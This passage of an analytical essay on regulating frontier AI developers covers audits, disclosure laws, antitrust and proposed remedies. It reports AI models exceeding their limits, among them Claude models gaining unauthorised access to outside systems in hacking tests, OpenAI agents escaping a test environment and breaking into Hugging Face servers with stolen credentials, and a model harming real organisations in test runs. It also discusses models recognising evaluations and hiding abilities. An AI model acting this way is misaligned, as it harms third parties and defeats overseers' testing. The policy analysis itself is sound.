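A heavy penalty can make up for a weak audit. Suppose the regulator in the first case asks the firm to declare its cost and pays that amount. A low-cost firm that declares 10 gains 6 whenever the audit fails. If q is 0.2, a fine of 24 removes the incentive to lie, and if q is 0.05, the fine must be 114. Frontier developers can afford large fines, so this could work well on them. But a regulator can punish a false claim only if the claim was specific enough to be false. As the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), companies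 do not make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk.

For an audit to succeed, the regulator must get the right records, the tests behind them must be reliable, the result must arrive in time, and someone must be able and willing to act on it. Small problems at each stage can together make the regulator weak. If each condition is met 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, q is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the expected rent is 1.77, more than half of what it would be with no audit.

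### Evidence that the firm controls

In October 2026, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low" as of July. Misalignment means that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. The researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training.

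They also judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic redacted much more in November, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more inside information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions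 mattered.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a private version can add. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

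Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because rivals only months behind would learn from the details. So although competition protects customers from high prices, it also gives developers a stronger motive to keep evidence from the public.

Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. The point about authority is correct, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The claim that METR lacks independence is harder to reconcile with its published work. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its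 conclusion. A government that could compel a developer to provide records might learn considerably more than METR has.

Frontier developers sometimes lack the private information that the economic models assume a firm has. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth incident in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed and that they came across only because they were assembling material for METR. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary, says the company had also not noticed an eleven-month gap in its screening for known chemical and biological weapons.

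Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as serious. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 400 working years to review them. Even a regulator with a legal right to every record would need a capable AI model to read them, and might have to rent one from a company it oversees.

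Employees are another source of evidence, but a dispute at OpenAI shows how insecure that source can be. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In October it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

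OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

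OpenAI has not published details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to inform an evaluator. But even if OpenAI was fully justified, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. The three researchers fear that this has already begun. Whistleblower laws offer limited help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a model may produce a worrying test result without anyone having broken the law.

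### Tests that a model may recognise

Companies built products that cheated on official tests long before AI. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote for that purpose.

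Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models a mixture of both and asked how likely each conversation was to be a test. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the test the higher probability 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Current models are far more capable, and may well be better at this too.

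A good test result is less reassuring if the model can recognise the test, although a model that does so may not behave differently. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and has a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2 percent. But if dangerous models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, the test catches only 45 percent of them, and a model that passes still has about a 12 percent chance of being dangerous.

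In a March review of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may be aware of testing more often than it believes, and that they may have hidden abilities.

Tests can also become too easy. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, although it thought the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When Anthropic's own tests of research ability became too easy in February, the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR pointed out. A survey of experienced users is evidence, but a regulator could hardly repeat it independently.

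If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may be holding back. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't or won't. Licensing often requires evidence that it can't or won't, because the applicant must demonstrate that the product is safe.

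### Cases that outlast the models

Competition law works slowly even when the evidence is good. Regulators must investigate, the company must have a chance to respond, and courts must hear appeals.

| Case | Start | Decision | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Justice Department against Google, over search | October 2020 | First court's remedies, September 2025 | Nearly 5 years |
| European Commission against Google, over shopping results | November 2010 | Final court ruling, September 2024 | Nearly 14 years |
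| US Federal Trade Commission against Meta, over Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | Agency lost, November 2025 | Nearly 5 years |
| Italian authority against Meta, over chatbots on WhatsApp | July 2025 | Temporary order, December 2025 | 5 months |

The AI market can change faster than courts decide cases. The Justice Department sued Google before ChatGPT existed. If the lead in frontier AI changed hands every four months, a five-year case would span about fifteen leaders. A case can also fail if the company loses its monopoly before the ruling. In the Meta case, the judge required the agency to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, and by 2025 Meta faced strong competition from TikTok and YouTube. Anthropic's dispute with Windsurf over access to Claude lasted only months and ended before a court could have held a trial.

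Delay also lets the harm continue and weakens deterrence. If a company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a fine due in ten years counts for only about 35 percent of its size. It would have to be almost three times as large to have the same deterrent effect as an immediate one.

But the Italian order shows that an authority can act within months if it does not wait for a final judgment. Temporary orders suit clear acts, such as excluding rivals from a service, because the authority can tell the company to stop. They are less useful when the authority must first find out why prices are high.

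Writing new rules is slow too. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how American agencies must follow so many procedures to make or update a rule that they increasingly avoid doing so. They rely instead on informal guidance and individual enforcement actions, which are less transparent and accountable.

Rules that define their target by technical features also become outdated quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of rules that apply to models above a threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used in training. Developers then found that further training could make an existing model much better at reasoning, and many thresholds did not cover the resulting models, even though these models were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold can also become too broad as technology improves,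 because smaller firms start to build models above it and some of these firms may be unable to comply.

### Who has the experts and the money

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were more generous in states where many farmers owned lorries, and stricter where railways depended on short journeys, on which lorries competed with them most.

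Regulation can favor developers over the public largely because each developer has far more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule would give three developers $100 million each and cost 100 million customers $5 each. Customers would lose $200 million more than developers gained, but each developer would have good reason to spend millions supporting the rule, while few customers would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $5.

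Regulatory capture can make rules stricter as well as weaker. A developer with hundreds of compliance staff may welcome an expensive licence that a start-up cannot afford. Capture can also happen without anyone trying to corrupt the process. If everyone who understands a model works for its developer, officials will ask those employees what is feasible, and their answers will reflect what suits the developer.

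Regulators have far fewer resources than the largest technology companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law across most of the American economy, had about 1,300 staff and a budget of roughly $425 million in 2024. The five largest American technology firms invested almost a thousand times that amount in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-equipped public bodies in the field, has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Regulators need enough staff who understand the systems more than they need to match what companies spend on building products, but companies can pay such staff far more.

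Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then about $3 million over the same years. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, spent more than $24 million in 2024. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 and opposes candidates who want stricter state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports regulation.

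These figures show that companies think policy is worth influencing and disagree about what it should be, but this does not prove capture. Influence can also strengthen a law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's defence that Anthropic played a key role in California's AI safety law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Mowshowitz is more critical of a bill Anthropic drafted for Congress, which would have overridden much of state law. In both cases, Anthropic helped write rules that would restrain it.

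Dickinson argues that capture is a reason to rely on old law. Large technology companies are well placed to shape a new AI statute, but they have much less influence over general principles of fraud, contract and negligence that courts developed long before the companies existed. This suggests that capture is a serious danger for an agency that issues licences and works with the same few firms for years, but a smaller one for a court that hears a single lawsuit.

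### What overseers can do despite the gap

Governments can build their own expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models, including Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published these findings in August 2026, before Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October.

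The episode also shows the limits of state testing. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, its standard practice at the time, so its own test exposed outsiders to harm. It was also testing a version without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. An agency that could buy only the public version would learn much less about what the underlying model can do.

METR's access has improved as well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four took part voluntarily, so the arrangement is better evidence of what outsiders can do with access than of how a reluctant company would behave. It also illustrates an advantage of concentration. Ball points out that frontier AI is fairly easy to keep track of through law because only a few firms build it.

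Other regulators have long overseen firms that know more than the regulators do. Drug companies know their products better than the US Food and Drug Administration does, but they may not sell a new drug until they provide evidence that it is safe and effective. The agency's statisticians can reanalyse the trial data. If the evidence is unconvincing, the company must wait, so it has a strong reason to provide more. In the earlier example, the equivalent would be paying a firm nothing until it proved its cost. The drawback is that useful drugs reach the public later.

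Bank supervision has a more mixed record. Since 2007, European regulators have let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much of a loss they must be able to absorb. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that these models systematically predicted too few defaults on loans by German banks. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk the models understated, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. This is an information rent, and the banks obtained it even though supervisors had approved the models.

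Regulators can also find a problem and still fail to get it fixed in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

Many laws can be enforced without looking inside a model. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after travelling. The passenger kept a screenshot, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. It did not matter how the chatbot worked or why it made the mistake. The tribunal also rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

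This approach depends on the victim noticing the harm. The airline passenger knew about the broken promise, but someone whose assistant steers them towards a sponsored product may never suspect it, just as most readers in the e-book experiment did not. A shopper who pays more because competing pricing agents avoid a price war has no screenshot or similar evidence to take to court.

### Which tools weaken most?

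Nobody has measured how much less effective each regulatory tool is against a frontier developer than against an ordinary large firm, so any ranking is a judgement. Disclosure duties probably lose the most effectiveness when a company must assess its own risks, because outsiders cannot check its records or methods. Duties to report specific events, such as a break-in, lose less, although the company has to notice the event first.

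Licensing is much less useful if it relies on a model behaving well in a test. Requiring developers to prove safety in other ways, as drug regulators do, would reduce this problem, but good enough proof may not yet exist. Licensing is also vulnerable to regulatory capture, because the regulator depends on the few firms it regulates for expertise.

Some parts of competition law weaken more than others. A monopoly case may outlast any firm's lead, and cartel laws are hard to apply to software that keeps prices high without any agreement. Authorities can still block mergers, ban exclusive contracts and order a company to stop excluding rivals, because these practices leave clear evidence. Market-conduct rules that require proof of intent have a similar weakness, but trading records still identify who placed each order.

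Consumer protection and liability probably weaken least when the harm is visible and its source is clear. A court doesn't need to understand the model to compare what a company promised with what the customer got, or to make the company pay for damage its product caused. However, liability claims usually come after the damage. That is acceptable for a wrong answer about an air fare, but much less so for the theft of a secret, which can't be undone, or a disaster that costs more than even the richest developer could pay.

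## Which remedies could narrow the gap, and what would they cost?

Most proposed remedies are meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it afterwards. Disclosure laws and public testing are intended to narrow the gap in information and capability. Access duties, separation rules and open-weight release are intended to weaken a leader's market power. Private regulators and insurers would take over some of the checking that public agencies struggle with. These remedies can conflict, because a rule that makes AI development safer may also leave fewer companies able to do it.

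### What the disclosure laws reveal

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

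New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In the EU, duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

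| Law | What developers must reveal | Who receives it | Internal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, summary of risk assessments at release, serious incidents within 15 days | The public, except that incident reports go to the state | Covered, but the state keeps the assessments confidential |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and a state office | Covered on terms close to California's |
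| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two states, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public, the state and the auditor | Covered as far as the company's framework covers them |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | The Commission and companies that build on the model; the public sees the data summary | Mostly exempt until the model reaches the market |

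California has the most specific rules on internal models. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn about a danger from an unreleased model, but customers, investors and rivals will not. Because the company writes the summary, officials need other evidence to check it.

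These laws mainly help regulators get the right records, which is one of the four conditions for a successful audit. In the earlier example, where each condition held 80 percent of the time, the firm kept an average information rent of 1.77. Perfect access to records would raise the audit's chance of success from 0.41 to 0.51 but lower the rent only to 1.46, because the other three conditions could still fail.

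Illinois's audits should make the evidence more reliable. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a similar bill in Congress that would require independent audits of large frontier developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Their earlier draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

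The industry's main objection concerns trade secrets. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that "aggressive" auditing could put them at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A duty of confidentiality for auditors would reduce that risk, as it does when accountants examine a company's books.

A harder problem is that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* But an auditor can check some things without new evaluation methods, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept complete logs and reported every incident. Such audits could have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening, but they could not establish that a model is safe.

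### Rules for market conduct

A developer could comply with all three state laws and still trade on a secret model, steer shoppers towards sponsors or cut off a rival, because none of these acts is a catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further. It requires developers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, and it bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act also lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess.

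In September 2026, American senators proposed disclosure duties for AI companies, to be enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, which already polices misleading business practices (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Giving the commission this job would not by itself make companies disclose anything about their conduct in markets, but the commission might notice problems that a safety office would ignore.

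Other laws regulate sellers that use AI. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. California prohibits using shared pricing algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Neither law would do much about agents that learn from public prices alone to avoid price wars. Notices to shoppers may also have little effect, like the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment.

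Legislators could forbid frontier developers to trade for their own profit. The Volcker rule, which restricts such trading by American banks, is a precedent. Its main difficulty has been distinguishing trades that a bank makes for itself from trades that serve customers. That problem would rarely arise with AI developers, because most have no trading customers. No leading American developer is known to trade on its unreleased models, so a ban would cost them little today. However, the ban would have to cover outside investors who get early access to a model, or a developer could sell its advantage to a hedge fund.

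### Public testers, supervisory AI and public computers

A government that can test models itself depends less on what developers choose to reveal. Britain can do this, and in the United States an executive order called for a "voluntary" 30-day government review before new frontier models come out, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The government had reportedly considered 90 days. A voluntary review works only as long as developers cooperate, and a review just before release comes too late to address risks from developers' internal use of the models.

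The US government has also shown that it can act quickly using export controls, an old legal tool. Concerned about the capabilities of Claude Mythos and the more restricted Fable, it imposed controls on both for 18 days. It could move fast because the decision didn't require a long court case, but that also makes such powers risky for a company that disagrees with the government's assessment.

Regulators can use AI to supervise ordinary markets too. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, trained a program on Swiss construction tenders, some of which a cartel had rigged. It looked for statistical signs such as suspiciously close bids, and classified more than 80 percent of tenders correctly. Britain's competition authority has tested a similar tool on public procurement.

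Even good detection tools produce many false alarms when cartels are rare. If 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and the tool classifies 80 percent of each kind correctly, it flags 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. An agency can use such flags to decide where to investigate, but not as proof. The tool must also be trained on past cartels, and there are hardly any proven cases of collusion between AI agents.

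A supervisor that rents its AI from a frontier developer may reveal what it is investigating. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, although a company with a stronger internal model would still have an advantage. That advantage may not matter for many tasks. A model a few months old can read millions of logs or compare a company's statements with its records.

Public computing power is a modest remedy. California's SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the state must still find money for it. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost about £225 million, less than a thousandth of what the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025. A cluster of that size is too small to keep a public developer at the frontier, but it can give researchers independent of AI developers enough computing power to study models.

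### Access duties and separation

A non-discrimination duty would require a developer to sell access to its models on the same terms to everyone, including the makers of competing apps. The developer's own app would have to pay the same fee as its rivals, so if the fee left too little margin to make a profit (a margin squeeze), the app's separate accounts would expose this by showing a loss.

American courts rarely impose such duties. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forcing companies to share what they have built may discourage investment. European law is stricter towards dominant companies. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court ruled that refusing access to a platform designed for outside developers can be illegal even if rivals could survive without it. A company may still refuse if access would threaten the platform's security.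 The ruling could matter for frontier models sold to app makers, since these are also designed for outsiders, but only if the company selling the model is dominant.

The security exception is unavoidable, because nobody wants a developer to be forced to sell a powerful hacking model to every applicant. But it also gives the developer an excuse to refuse that outsiders may be unable to check. A narrower duty, such as two months' notice before any cut-off, would be easier to enforce. It would have given Windsurf time to find another supplier without forcing Anthropic to sell to OpenAI indefinitely.

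Interoperability rules help customers change providers. From January 2027, the EU will ban cloud companies from charging customers for switching to a competitor. A similar rule for AI agents could let customers take their agent's instructions, settings and stored history with them. The main drawbacks are that common formats can become outdated and that a badly designed export function gives thieves another way to steal data.

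Structural separation would forbid companies that supply models from selling applications. A developer without an app has no reason to shut out rival apps, so regulators would not need to police its terms as closely. But separation can raise prices by adding a second markup, which took the price from $60 to $80 in the earlier example. That markup almost disappears if many app makers compete.

The United States tried such a separation in 1980, when the Federal Communications Commission required AT&T to offer data-processing services only through a separate subsidiary. By 1986 the commission had concluded that the costs outweighed the benefits, and it began to replace separation with equal-access rules. Separating AI models from applications would be harder, because a chatbot is both the model and the product. Developers also use their own applications to learn where their models fail.

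### Open weights and their safety cost

Publishing a model's weights is the strongest form of access, because the developer can't later withdraw the model or raise its price. Researchers can also examine the model itself. But open weights do little to reduce a lead of a few months.

The safety risk comes from the same lack of control. Just Security notes that a company that hosts its own model can monitor requests and block dangerous ones, but nobody can do this for a model that people run themselves. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can cheaply remove that training. If a developer discovers a danger after release, it can't recall the copies.

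The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on how much the model adds to what people can already do. Open weights are a reasonable way to increase competition in translation or customer service, where misuse is a limited problem. They are much riskier for a model that can break into well-defended networks. Delaying the release helps if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities, as Project Glasswing's members could, but it may not help against biological weapons, because defenses against them can't be deployed as quickly as a software update.

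Distillation makes it harder to control the spread of a leading developer's capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable when developing Kimi K3. If so, selling access to a closed model can eventually lead to an open-weight model with some of the same abilities. American policymakers therefore have to choose between keeping a leading developer's prices down and preventing others from copying its capabilities.

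### Private regulators, auditors and insurers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious failures, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

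This could solve part of the expertise problem, because private regulators can pay higher salaries and change their methods without new legislation. Ball's framework for private governance is similar but voluntary. Developers would join in return for protection from some lawsuits over what their customers do with a model. If the private regulator were too lenient, injured people would bear some of the losses themselves.

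The main worry about both proposals is that a developer that can choose its own regulator may choose the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks shopped around for good ratings on mortgage securities.

A field experiment suggests that better auditing rules can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the plants then polluted less.

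Rechecks would be less reliable for AI, because measuring whether a model might deceive its developer is much harder than measuring smoke. The other two changes carry over well, but a fee that doesn't depend on the result is not enough on its own. A developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, and with only a handful of frontier developers, an auditor that lost one client might lose a quarter of its income.

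Insurance would give developers a financial reason to be safer, since riskier ones would pay higher premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argued that this should influence smaller developers more than the richest ones. Insurers also need data on past losses, and several American insurers have sought to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they do not yet know what to charge. The nuclear industry offers one solution. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and then share the cost of a larger accident at anyone's plant, up to a combined total of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. The same arrangement would give AI developers a reason to monitor one another, but also more occasions to discuss plans that competitors should keep to themselves.

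### What developers proposed in autumn 2026

In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators and called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of frontier AI progress. On September 29, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry.

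Three of these would apply directly to internal models. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed companies would test frontier models, and the government could block internal use or training as well as public release. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. This goes well beyond any of the laws now in force.

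The speed limit would require a developer to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has delayed training its next model by about six weeks to improve security and alignment.

A waiting period would also affect concentration. In the earlier example of the intelligence feedback loop, successive generations took 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. If a wait added three months to each generation after the first, those four would take 11, 8.3, 6.6 and 5.4 months. At the pace of the last generation, a rival three months behind would then trail by about half a generation instead of one and a quarter. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. A wait of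 14 days would make little difference.

The rule would be hard to enforce. A programmer might use the new model to fix ordinary software that the training team also relies on, and an inspector would have to decide whether the rule covers that. Developers might also release several smaller improvements so that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this because they would see which models the research staff used.

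Other developers made less detailed proposals on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

Anthropic had privately asked congressional offices for less, in a draft bill that Politico published in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would also have let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this condition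 on fees would be too weak a safeguard.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned older proposals into legal language and left out ideas the company was still working on. Mowshowitz (2026) thought this reply missed the point, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft a company circulates becomes the starting point for negotiation. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The November principles are much stricter than the draft, but they are not yet a bill.

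Senators have discussed putting the burden of proof on developers. Under a draft from September, the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. A weak federal law could therefore leave less oversight than California, New York and Illinois provide together.

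### A narrow antitrust exemption

Developers that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, whatever their motives. In July, seven weeks before Amodei's first essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and assistance on listed security risks, which include weapons, attacks on infrastructure, theft by hostile countries and loss of control over AI. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI if they notified the Justice Department first.

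Under the bill, reducing those risks would have to be the companies' whole purpose, or all but an insubstantial part of it, and they would have to prove this if someone sued. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase security risks overall.

*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) does not make clear some gaps in the Act's text. The explicit ban on price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts applies when companies exchange information, but not when they agree to delay or limit AI. Safety must still be the only purpose of such an agreement, which should rule out price-fixing, but a company accused of a boycott would have more room to argue that its purpose was safety. Companies must give notice of a delay but need not wait for approval, and the government must keep the notice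 secret, so customers could pay for a slower product without knowing why. Higher prices would not be grounds for stopping companies that acted in good faith.

Lawyers who advised the bill's sponsors make the case for it in Just Security. They argue that antitrust fears have kept leading developers from even discussing how to counter distillation. Official advice on a planned agreement often takes months. They also imagine several developers jointly restricting new models to trusted partners, which could slow imitators. That may be good for security, but it would turn the selective access that worries the OECD into a collective policy.

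Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption and preferred official guidance, which agencies can change more easily than a law. One pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety. Another thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued four developers in September.

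The politics of an antitrust exemption are confused. Senators had sought to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But the Trump administration dismissed the developers' own request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who argue for stronger competition policy in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, took a similar view and called the request "a ruse", though they still wanted safety talks to take place within a suitable structure.

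### The charge of capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large developer with one family of models can absorb but makers of many small custom models cannot.

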